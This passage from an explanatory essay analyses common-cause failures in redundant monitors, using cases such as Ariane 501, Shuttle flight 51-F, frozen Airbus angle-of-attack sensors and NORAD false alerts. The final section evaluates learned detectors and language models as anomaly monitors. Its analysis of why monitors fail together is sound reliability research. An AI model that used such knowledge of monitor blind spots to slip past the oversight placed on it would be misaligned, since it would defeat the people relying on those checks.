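The suggested values are more than twice those in the handbook that SINTEF's research project had published two years earlier. They are also above the range in IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems. The standard's checklist of about 40 questions gives sensors a beta factor ($\beta$) between 1% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen criticize the checklist because many questions are ambiguous, the scores come without explanation, and a plant can improve on one or more points without changing its $\beta$.

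The 15% is itself partly a judgment. The level transmitters, for example, had 54 hidden failures. Of these, 41 occurred singly and 13 occurred in three shared events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from these numbers in three ways:

- Dividing the 13 shared failures by all 54 gives 24%. This is probably too high for a typical redundant pair, because it counts transmitters that failed together even if they belonged to different safety systems.
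- Treating every shared event as a double failure gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. This ignores seven of the nine transmitters in the largest event.
- The third method asks how likely another transmitter in the same group was to fail when one did. It assumes groups of nine, the size of the largest event, and gives (9 × 8 + 2 × 2 × 1) / (8 × 54), or 18%.

Hauge and colleagues gave most weight to the third method, then chose a common value of 15% for all transmitters because some types had very few shared failures. Estimates also varied widely between sites. For shutdown valves, which had the most data, they ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. An engineer who uses the average for a particular plant could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

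Many of the shared failures started with human error. One faulty test procedure led staff to miscalibrate a gas detector and possibly about ten more. Staff set the measuring range backwards on three pressure transmitters. The nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit their vessels. Plants often did not notice that such failures were connected and simply replaced a broken detector with another of the same type.

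If $\beta$ is 15% and SINTEF's correction applies, the two-out-of-three vote in the example misses 0.33% of leaks. That is only three times better than one monitor alone, compared with more than thirty times better if the errors were independent.

Nuclear data suggest less dependence between sensors. *NUREG/CR-5500, Vol. 2*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers Westinghouse reactor shutdown systems from 1984 to 1995. It estimates that a pressure sensor fails 1.2 times in 10,000 demands and that at least two out of three fail together 7.7 times in a million. This is about 180 times as often as if sensors failed independently, but it corresponds to a beta factor of only about 3% by SINTEF's definition. Both estimates are uncertain. The single-sensor estimate rests on very few failures, and the joint-failure estimate ranges from 0.75 to 25 in a million.

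The NRC also keeps a larger database of common-cause failures. Using its records for 1997 to 2015, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) report in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* that 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both. In a group of three, 1.4% disable exactly two and 0.5% disable all three. These values would give the leak monitors a miss rate of about 0.014% under the any-one rule and 0.08% under the two-out-of-three rule. However, the values are for pumps, valves, generators and similar equipment, and the report has no separate estimates for sensors.

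The nuclear values for pairs and trios are about half those from 1991 to 2005. The number of recorded events has fallen even faster, from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. This is good for the plants but makes the estimates harder to update. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, warn that analysts may need a new method because there are so few failures to count.

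Ma and colleagues also separate the estimates by cause. Failures caused by the environment are two to three times as likely as average to be shared, while those caused by a fault inside the component are about half as likely as average. An engineer therefore has more reason to check the other monitors after finding moisture in one than after finding a worn part.

### Identical software and the loss of Ariane 501

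A programming fault is present in every copy of a program from the start. If two identical monitors receive the same inputs, a fault that makes one fail will make the other fail too, so the beta factor for such faults is close to 100%.

Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, on 4 June 1996 because the same software error shut down both of its inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and motion. One unit was active and the other stood ready to take over, but both ran the same software, reused from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a value that depended on this speed grew too large for the 16-bit number into which the program converted it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket then veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight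 sequence.

The inquiry board found that the designers had mainly considered random hardware faults. Shutting down the broken unit and switching to an identical one is a reasonable response to such faults, but it did not help here because both units had the same software fault. The units were guidance equipment, not monitors, but two copies of a monitoring program would share a fault in the same way.

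### Separately written programs

An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that the majority would nearly always be right. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. It reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, though this leaves open whether such models err on different cases.

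Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program was a kind of monitor, since it read radar data and determined whether an object was a threat. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

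Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. A statistical test rejected independence with 99% confidence.

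On average, one version failed in 0.07% of cases, and a majority of three failed in 0.004%. If versions with the same average failure rate had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed in about 0.00015% of cases. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, but the rate was still about 27 times what it would have been with independent failures. A case counted as a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the final decision on whether to launch an interceptor. The experiment is therefore better evidence about errors in the whole calculation than about wrong final decisions.

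The results started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the programmers had followed a casual process and tested too little. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own experiments, which used six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

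In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults misses the point, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, as faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had done in their own programs. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were independent.

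The best evidence in the dispute is a later experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Four universities produced 20 versions, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. Again, the versions did not fail independently. A single version failed in 0.6% of cases on average, and at least two of a group of three failed in 0.02%, about twice the rate expected if failures were independent. The excess was much smaller than in the first experiment, so no single correction factor will suit every program. In both experiments, voting among separately written versions still reduced failures considerably, whereas voting among copies of one version would not have reduced them at all.

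### Cases that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even when the people who wrote them never spoke to each other. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on the NASA experiment, points out that parts can wear out independently, but nothing guarantees that programmers' design mistakes will show up independently. When Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

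Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had turned this into a mathematical model in 1985. They assign each case a difficulty $\theta$, which is the probability that a newly written version fails on it. The average of $\theta$ over all cases, $E[\theta]$, is the failure rate of a typical version. For any particular case, two teams that work separately both produce a failing version with probability $\theta \times \theta$. Averaging this over all cases gives

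$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the result for independent failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty across cases. A variance cannot be negative, so in this model separate teams never do better than the independent result, and they match it only if every case is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 2% of leaks are hard to detect and a monitor misses 40% of them, but it misses only 0.2% of the rest. Its average miss rate is 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 1%. Two such monitors both miss a leak with probability 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002², or 0.32%, which is about 32 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these double misses come from the 2% of leaks that are hard to detect.

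With three such monitors, a two-out-of-three vote misses 0.70% of leaks, which is hardly better than a single monitor. The vote almost never misses an easy leak, but a single monitor rarely does either. On hard leaks, each monitor misses 40% and the vote still misses 35%. If each monitor missed 60% of hard leaks, the vote would miss 65%, which is worse than one monitor. The any-one rule misses only 0.13% of all leaks because it needs only one monitor to detect a hard leak.

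These dependent errors are easy to overlook in testing. If engineers tested the three monitors only on easy leaks, each would miss 0.2%, their misses would be independent, and the vote would miss about one leak in 80,000. In real use, the vote would miss about one in 140. Its miss rate depends on the operational profile, the mix of situations a system meets in practice. A test set with too few hard cases will make the monitors look both better and more independent than they are.

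Eckhardt and Lee's model treats difficulty as known, which it rarely is. Engineers can list situations they expect to be hard, but a monitor can also fail on cases nobody thought of. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why joint failures occur than for predicting how many there will be.

### Building monitors that fail on different cases

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A case that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. The probability that a version of each kind fails on the same case is

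$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose there are two kinds of leak monitor, and each misses 40% of a different 2% of leaks and 0.2% of the rest. Each still misses about 1% of leaks overall. The probability that both miss the same leak is 2 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.96 × 0.002², or about 0.0036%. This is roughly a third of the rate for independent monitors and about one-ninetieth of the rate for two monitors of the same kind.

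Even if the difficulties overlap, a mixed pair of monitors fails together no more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs. This is because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, so $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$ is at most the average of $E[\theta_A^2]$ and $E[\theta_B^2]$. If one method is much less reliable than the other, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better unmixed pair, so difference alone doesn't justify adding a poor monitor.

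For the same reason, it can help to use monitors that rely on different physical measurements. A level transmitter can go wrong when the density of the liquid changes, and Hauge and colleagues note that using two measuring principles may be important in vessels where this happens. They expect less benefit for pressure transmitters, which work more consistently across operating conditions. Diversity also makes maintenance mistakes more likely, because the more types of device a plant has, the less often a technician works on each one. Some industries avoid diversity for this reason, according to Rausand and Lundteigen.

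Separate teams may not write very different programs. If they all work from one specification, a mistake in it can end up in every version. A very detailed specification can also push the teams toward the same design, which Knight and Leveson thought was a weakness of the later UCLA method. Even different programs offer no protection against an incorrect input that they all receive.

If a machine has a safe state, designers can run two different programs and switch to that state when the results differ, without working out which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared the results of two programs and turned the signals red if they differed. On the Airbus A310, a similar comparison disconnected the system that moves the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. This arrangement catches any error that only one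 program makes but misses errors that both make in the same way, so its safety depends on how rarely those shared errors occur.

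## When the same wrong data reaches every monitor

Monitors that all receive the same wrong reading will make the same mistake, even if their programs are written in different ways, and adding more of them doesn't help. If a shared sensor fails to detect 0.2% of leaks, a hundred monitors that rely on it will miss at least 0.2%. Two monitors with separate sensors would together miss only 0.01% if each missed 1% of leaks independently.

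Even separate sensors can fail in the same way, as happened with the sensors that protected the Space Shuttle's main engines from overheating.

### The Space Shuttle's engine temperature redline

Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had a turbine that drove its fuel pump. Overheating could mean that the turbine was about to destroy the engine, so the engine had a temperature limit, or redline. Howell (1987), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle*, calculated for NASA whether flying with the redline was safer than flying without it.

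Two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving the fuel turbine, and the engine's computer applied these rules to them:

- If a reading stayed above the redline for at least 40 milliseconds, it counted as a vote to shut the engine down.
- If a reading rose above 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 2,440 degrees Fahrenheit), the computer treated it as impossible, disqualified the sensor and ignored it from then on.
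- While both sensors were in use, one vote was not enough to stop the engine. Once the computer had disqualified one sensor, the other could stop the engine alone.
- If the computer disqualified both, the engine kept running without protection.

The third rule kept the engine protected after one sensor broke, but it also made a false shutdown more likely. Disqualification caught only sensors that failed obviously. The Los Angeles Times article *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* put the highest safe temperature at about 1,300 degrees Fahrenheit. The computer therefore could not distinguish a broken sensor that read between the redline and 2,440 degrees from an overheating turbine.

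The order of failures mattered too. If one sensor went off the scale and the other then drifted past the redline, the computer shut down a healthy engine. If the drifting sensor failed first and the other then went off the scale, the engine kept running with no protection.

### Flight 51-F

Challenger lifted off on 29 July 1985 with seven people aboard. According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), sensor A on engine 1 showed the first signs of failure at 120 seconds and then began to drift. Sensor B failed at 221 seconds, and the computer detected that its reading was bad. At 343 seconds, sensor A drifted past the redline. It was the only sensor still in use, so the computer shut the engine down.

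The engine was almost certainly healthy. According to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the Johnson Space Center's newspaper, engineers would have expected an oxidizer valve to change position if the pump had really been running hot, but it had not moved. The discharge pressures were also normal. Flight controllers in Houston received the same temperature readings as the engine's computer, so having more people or computers check those two readings would not have exposed the fault. The valve and the pressures could expose it because they did not depend on the temperature sensors.

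Challenger was already fast enough to reach a lower orbit on two engines, although it might have had to land in Spain if the engine had stopped even a few seconds earlier. The Shuttle's software automatically switched off the temperature limits on the other two engines so that another bad sensor could not stop a second engine. About seven minutes into the flight, Challenger was fast enough to reach a runway in Europe on one engine, so Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had the crew switch the limits back on. She preferred to have the protection whenever the Shuttle could survive another shutdown.

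At 493 seconds, a sensor on engine 3 also drifted past the redline, and about three seconds later it went off the scale. The engine's other sensor was still within limits but had risen close to the redline. By now Challenger was past the point at which it could lose a second engine and still dispose of its external fuel tank safely. Howard called for the crew to inhibit the limits again, and the two engines carried Challenger to orbit.

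It's unclear whether her call prevented a second shutdown. Tom Holloway, who led the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether the remaining sensor would have stopped the engine. The call was also risky because, with the limits off, the computer would not have stopped a turbine that really was overheating.

The sensors shared a weakness. Each contained a very thin platinum wire, and the engine's manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had been investigating broken wires since November 1983. It found that the wire weakened when workers brazed parts of the sensor together at 1,970 degrees Fahrenheit. The Los Angeles Times attributes the July shutdown to this problem. The manufacturing process was thus a coupling factor, because it exposed every sensor of that model to the same cause of failure. Rocketdyne had already developed a version brazed at 1,800 degrees, and NASA fitted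 it for the next flight, in August.

### Howell's estimate and its independence assumption

Howell's data on the old Model 71 sensor contain 26 failures in about 265,000 seconds of operation. The computer disqualified 22 of the failed sensors immediately. The other four drifted into the redline region and cast false votes before they went off the scale.

Howell derives the risk from twelve possible sequences of events, but a shorter calculation gives nearly the same result. Given the failure rate, a sensor has about a 5% chance of failing during a 520-second flight. If the two sensors on an engine fail independently, both fail in about 0.25% of flights. They cause a false shutdown if the second failure is a false vote, as 4 of the 26 failures were. The chance of a false shutdown is therefore 0.038% per engine and 0.11% for three engines, or one flight in about 880.

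Howell compares this with the risk of having no redline. The engine records covered 682 successful firings and 28 cases of overheating. Engineers believed six of the 28 could recur in flight, and five of those involved the fuel turbine. From these five, Howell estimates that a fuel turbine would overheat dangerously in 3.3% of three-engine flights. The redline would fail to detect about one in 2,100 of these events. If a false shutdown is as bad as an undetected overheating, the redline reduces the total risk by a factor of 29, and Howell highly recommends flying with it.

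Howell assumes that the sensors fail independently. A simulation of 60 million engine firings gave matching results, but it used the same assumption, so it checks only the mathematics.

Flight 51-F gives some reason to doubt the assumption. If false shutdowns happened once in 880 flights, there would be about a 2% chance of at least one in the first nineteen flights. If each of the six fuel-turbine sensors had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, three or more would fail in only about one flight in 460. Both figures describe the same flight, so they count as one piece of evidence, and a single unlucky flight can't settle the question. The weak wires are a stronger reason for doubt because they physically explain why several sensors might fail close together.

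The table below shows how much shared sensor failures could matter. It keeps Howell's failure rates but varies the beta factor, which is the share of sensor failures that affect both sensors on an engine.

| Assumption | False shutdown, per flight | Undetected overheating, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Redline, sensors fail independently | 0.11% | 0.002% |
| Redline, 10% of failures strike both sensors | 0.32% | 0.006% |
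| Redline, sensors always fail together | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| No redline | 0% | 3.3% |

A beta factor of 10% nearly triples the rate of false shutdowns, and complete dependence raises it about twentyfold. Howell's recommendation holds in both cases, but it is less secure under complete dependence because the 3.3% rests on only five events and the true figure could plausibly be a third as high. If it were, false shutdowns from sensors that always failed together would outnumber the cases of overheating that the redline prevented. The redline might still be worth having, since Challenger survived a false shutdown and an overheated turbine was a sign of impending catastrophe.

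The estimate also leaves out the danger Howard faced of losing a second engine. If engines failed independently and the limits stayed on, sensor faults would falsely shut down two engines in about one flight in 2.3 million. On 51-F, sensors failed on two engines within five minutes of each other. A weakness shared by every sensor of one model can affect all three engines, so multiplying the engines' separate risks could greatly understate the danger.

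Better sensors reduce the risk whether or not their failures are independent. For the newer Model 81, Howell estimates a false shutdown in 0.016% of flights, about a seventh of the earlier figure. This estimate is rough because the new sensor had failed only twice and had never cast a false vote. Howell assumed its proportion of false votes would match the old model's.

### Two frozen sensors and a working third

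A working third sensor would have helped engine 1 on flight 51-F, but a majority vote protects against a faulty sensor only while most sensors are right. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. All seven people on board died.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilots can raise the angle. XL Airways was about to return the leased aircraft to its owner, and the crew wanted to demonstrate this protection by slowing down until it activated.

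*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) is an account of the accident by two investigators from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during cruise. Their vanes stuck at nearly the same angle, 4.2 and 3.7 degrees according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report. Those angles were normal for cruise, so nothing looked wrong at the time.

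As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed a cruising angle, so the protection never activated. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, from which the BEA investigators infer that the third sensor was working. The captain increased thrust and tried to lower the nose, but he lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

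The sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for such flights and improvised the test at about 4,000 feet, far below the altitude specified in Airbus's test manual. They also never corrected the tail's trim, which was holding the nose up.

Albright's case study reproduces the BEA's findings, including that the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning of the frozen sensors, which had stuck at almost the same time and angle. The findings also show that a different check detected a discrepancy. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. When the two results disagreed, a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

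A later incident shows in more detail how the computers can reject a correct sensor. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard. According to Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), the flight control computers average the three readings and reject any that lies too far from the average. As long as they have not rejected sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two for further calculations.

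This rule fails when two sensors are stuck at the same wrong value. If both read 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 7.5, the average is 5.5, which is 1 degree from each wrong reading and 2 degrees from the correct one. Whatever the values, the correct reading is always twice as far from the average as each wrong one, so the computers will reject the correct sensor first.

This time, the frozen sensors caused a false alarm instead of a miss. The angle that activates the protection decreases as an aircraft flies faster, and it fell below 4.5 degrees during the climb. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain pulled back on the control stick and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower, but he had to keep pulling to hold the altitude.

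The computers rejected the third sensor about a minute after the dive began, and the maintenance display then listed a fault in that sensor. This wrong vote also misled the technicians on the ground, who first suggested looking up the three readings and, if necessary, switching off the third sensor's data unit. The crew did so, and nothing improved. After seeing the readings, the technicians suspected the other two sensors. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off one of those sensors' data units, which disabled the protection and restored normal control.

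The manufacturer found no contamination or damage that explained why the sensors had stuck. Within five weeks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required crews to have a procedure for switching off two of the three data units. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then dealt with replacing the sensors.

### Upside-down sensors on a Proton rocket

Sensors can be wrong from the start if they are installed incorrectly. A Russian Proton-M rocket crashed 32 seconds after liftoff from Baikonur on 2 July 2013. Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013) reports that the investigating commission found the manufacturer had incorrectly installed three yaw-rate sensors, which measured how fast the rocket was turning left or right.

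According to AmericaSpace, investigators found that several of the rocket's sensors were upside down, with arrows that should have pointed toward the top of the rocket pointing the other way. The control system therefore received false information and tried to correct a motion that the rocket was not making, which made the rocket swing wildly. TASS quotes the commission's chairman as saying that the control system registered a yaw angle beyond the limit at the thirteenth second of flight.

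Comparing these three sensors with one another could not have revealed the mistake. If a rocket turns left at 2 degrees per second, three inverted sensors all show it turning right at 2 degrees per second, and the vote is unanimous. The mistake would also be hard to see in the readings before launch, because a rocket on its pad is hardly turning and inverting a reading near zero barely changes it. To find the mistake, engineers would need to inspect the mounting, turn the sensors in a known direction, or compare them with another measurement.

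The fault was physically visible. SpaceNews reports that several sensors showed signs of having been forced into place, consistent with a 180-degree installation error. The Investigative Committee of Russia said that workers had fitted them in 2011, and it charged an assembler, two supervisors and a military representative. No check caught the error before the launch two years later.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

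False data can also enter a system after the sensors have measured correctly. This happened repeatedly at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which combined data from satellites and radars to warn of a missile attack on the United States or Canada.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass missile attack. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, traced the error to test data that had entered the live warning system. The National Security Archive attributes the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack, and disputes the common story that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD recognized the mistake within three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

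The false alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported on them to the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that prepared the messages, and it began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random.

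Early on 3 June, the display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to the president, says that the count soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's own display showed no missiles, because its data travelled by another route.

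Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The officers could check for missiles themselves because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to every command post as well as to NORAD.

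An automatic check added after the 3 June alarm did less well. Engineers had changed the computer program to recognize the same error, but when the fault recurred on 6 June, the check did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The officers again found no missiles in the direct sensor data.

The human response had flaws. On 3 June it took 33 minutes to stand the bomber crews down, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater describe an air of confusion and ask whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began amid such false data.

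To correct the problem, NORAD began checking that outgoing messages matched the data behind them and installed a display of what it was sending. It also removed missile counts from the line-check messages. At the Strategic Air Command, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

### Requiring different kinds of sensor to agree

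The missile-warning system had a further safeguard, which its designers called dual phenomenology. It used two kinds of sensor that responded to different physical effects. Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and radars detected the missile itself. Officers could check one against the other before concluding that an attack was real.

Each kind of sensor raised false alarms, but usually for different reasons. The satellites picked up infrared sources other than missiles, both in the atmosphere and on the ground. In October 1979, an old rocket body falling out of orbit registered on radar as a missile launched from a submarine. A spent rocket has no burning motor, so an infrared satellite should not register it as a launch. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this benefit from combining methods when the cases that are hard for one are easy for another.

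Officers made such checks often. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four incidents, including the false alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater list no real attack among the four.

If an alarm requires both kinds of sensor, however, a miss by either one can prevent it, just as under the rule that all monitors must agree. Waiting for both also takes time. Satellites should detect a missile shortly after launch, but the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles would detect one several minutes later, in a flight of about half an hour. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner. The Strategic Air Command had therefore been starting its bombers' engines on ambiguous warnings, a step it could easily reverse, while officers waited for better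 evidence.

Using different kinds of sensor also helps only if their data reach the decision-maker by separate routes. In June 1980 the satellites and radars were working correctly, but a single chip corrupted the message that summarized their results. An officer who had only that summary could not have checked it, however many kinds of sensor had contributed to it.

The Shuttle's engine computer already monitored the discharge pressures that later helped to show that engine 1 was healthy, but the redline used temperature alone. A rule that also required abnormal pressure would probably have prevented the false shutdown on flight 51-F. But it could have delayed or blocked a necessary shutdown if a turbine overheated before the pressure changed, so engineers would have needed to know how reliably abnormal pressure accompanies overheating. A less drastic rule would have required abnormal pressure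 only after one temperature sensor had failed, when the remaining sensor could otherwise shut down the engine by itself.

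## How well AI models monitor, and how often they fail together

Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often gas detectors and pumps fail, alone and together. AI models have a much shorter record. Researchers have tested learned detectors on years of real spacecraft data, but most of what they know about shared errors between language models comes from exam questions and documents.

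### Learned detectors on spacecraft data

By far the largest public test of these detectors uses readings from two ESA missions. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 years of data from Mission 1 and three and a half from Mission 2, with more than 700 million data points each. Engineers and machine-learning specialists marked the unusual events by hand. They found 118 anomalies in Mission 1 and 31 in Mission 2, as well as 78 and 613 "rare nominal events" respectively. These are expected changes, such as a commanded manoeuvre or reset, that look odd in the data but are not faults.

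A detector's miss rate in this test is the share of events it never flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that match an event, lowered if it flags a lot of normal data. The table compares some of the original detectors with a newer one from *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Data | Events missed | Precision |
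|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting network (2024) | Mission 1, six channels | 11% | 15% |
| Forecasting network, weaker alarms discarded (2024) | Mission 1, six channels | 58% | 99.9% |
| Forecasting network, weaker alarms discarded (2024) | Mission 1, all channels | 13% | 5% |
| Five-standard-deviation rule (2024) | Mission 2, all channels | 3% | 20% |
| Alcarria and colleagues (2026) | Mission 1, all channels | 59% | 85% |
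| Alcarria and colleagues (2026) | Mission 2, all channels | 38% | 72% |

The forecasting network predicts each reading and raises an alarm when its prediction is far off. On six channels, discarding its weaker alarms removed nearly all the false ones but raised the share of events it missed from 11% to 58%. On all channels, its precision was only 5%. More channels give more chances of a false alarm, and a false alarm on one channel often spreads to linked channels.

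The 2026 detector had a harder task, because each month it learned only from the previous month's data, without labelled faults. Its precision was much higher than that of the older detectors on all channels, but it missed more events. On Mission 2 it also flagged about a fifth of the normal data. The two studies split the data differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, no detector in the table comes close to the leak monitors in the example, which miss 1% of leaks and raise a false alarm in 2% of safe countdowns.

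These miss rates are also weak evidence about dangerous faults, because the benchmark counts flagging rare nominal events as a success, and those make up 95% of the marked events in Mission 2. A rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from its average missed only 3% of events there. But when Kotowski and colleagues looked only at real anomalies, no algorithm could accurately pick out nine of them from so many planned events.

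A good result on one spacecraft may not carry over to another. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of neural network on each of two missions. It missed about 37% of anomalies on both, but its precision was 83% on Mission 1 and 15% on Mission 2. They say they count whole events, but the 98% accuracy they report for this network on Mission 1 doesn't fit their own event formula. The figures may therefore count single data points instead, though the drop in precision is large either way.

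### Language models reading sensor data

General-purpose language models need no training on a particular spacecraft, which makes them attractive as monitors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, on simulated satellite data. The simulated faults made a star sensor or gyroscope freeze at one value, read too high or low by a fixed amount, or drift. With data from a single sensor, the models correctly classified up to 71% of time windows as normal or faulty. With data from many sensors at once, they classified between 41% and 57% correctly, about as good as guessing.

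The multi-sensor test may understate what language models can do. The models saw only five or ten seconds of data at a time, compared with several minutes for a single sensor. However, Liu and colleagues chose these settings because they worked best in early trials. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The most useful result for redundancy concerns frozen sensors, the fault that kept the computers on XL Airways flight 888T from detecting the stall. Liu and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1, penalizing both misses and false alarms. On a single frozen sensor, Qwen3 scored 0.78 and a specialized forecasting detector scored 0. On frozen sensors in multi-sensor data, the detector scored between 0.86 and 0.95 and Qwen3 scored 0.45 or less. The detector probably failed on the single sensor because a constant value is easy to forecast, leaving no forecasting error to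 flag. In the multi-sensor data, the other sensors could show that the frozen sensor's reading should have been changing.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on a real gyroscope fault that damaged a satellite in July 2022. The model flagged the fault as soon as it began, but had already raised two false alarms lasting about a minute in total. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms. When the researchers retrieved similar past data instead, the model raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes. One fault is not enough to establish a miss rate.

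A language model can also check another monitor's conclusion instead of looking for faults itself. In Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026), *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, a larger Qwen model judged whether a proposed fault was valid, using summary figures from four pressure and temperature sensors. It accepted 100 of 149 correct proposals and rejected 28 of 38 wrong ones, so it missed about a quarter of the errors and objected to about a third of the correct diagnoses.

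The reviewer might do worse on a real classifier's errors. Lopes and colleagues made the wrong proposals by picking another fault at random, but a real classifier tends to confuse faults that look alike, which the reviewer might also find hard to tell apart. When the reviewer had to choose among nine faults without a proposal, its first choice was right only 35% of the time.

### Faults that every detector misses

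Some faults seem to be hard for every method. Kotowski and colleagues report that no algorithm they tested detected some of the most challenging spacecraft events. The same happens with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used to compare fault detectors. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) notes that most studies leave out three of the plant's 20 faults because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. The paper includes all 20, and its neural network gives faulty data a higher anomaly score than normal data about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

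Leaving out the three faults makes the detectors look better and more independent than they are, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Neither source gives a co-failure rate, the share of cases in which every monitor in a group is wrong. Researchers have measured that rate for language models, but on other tasks.

### Language models often make the same mistake

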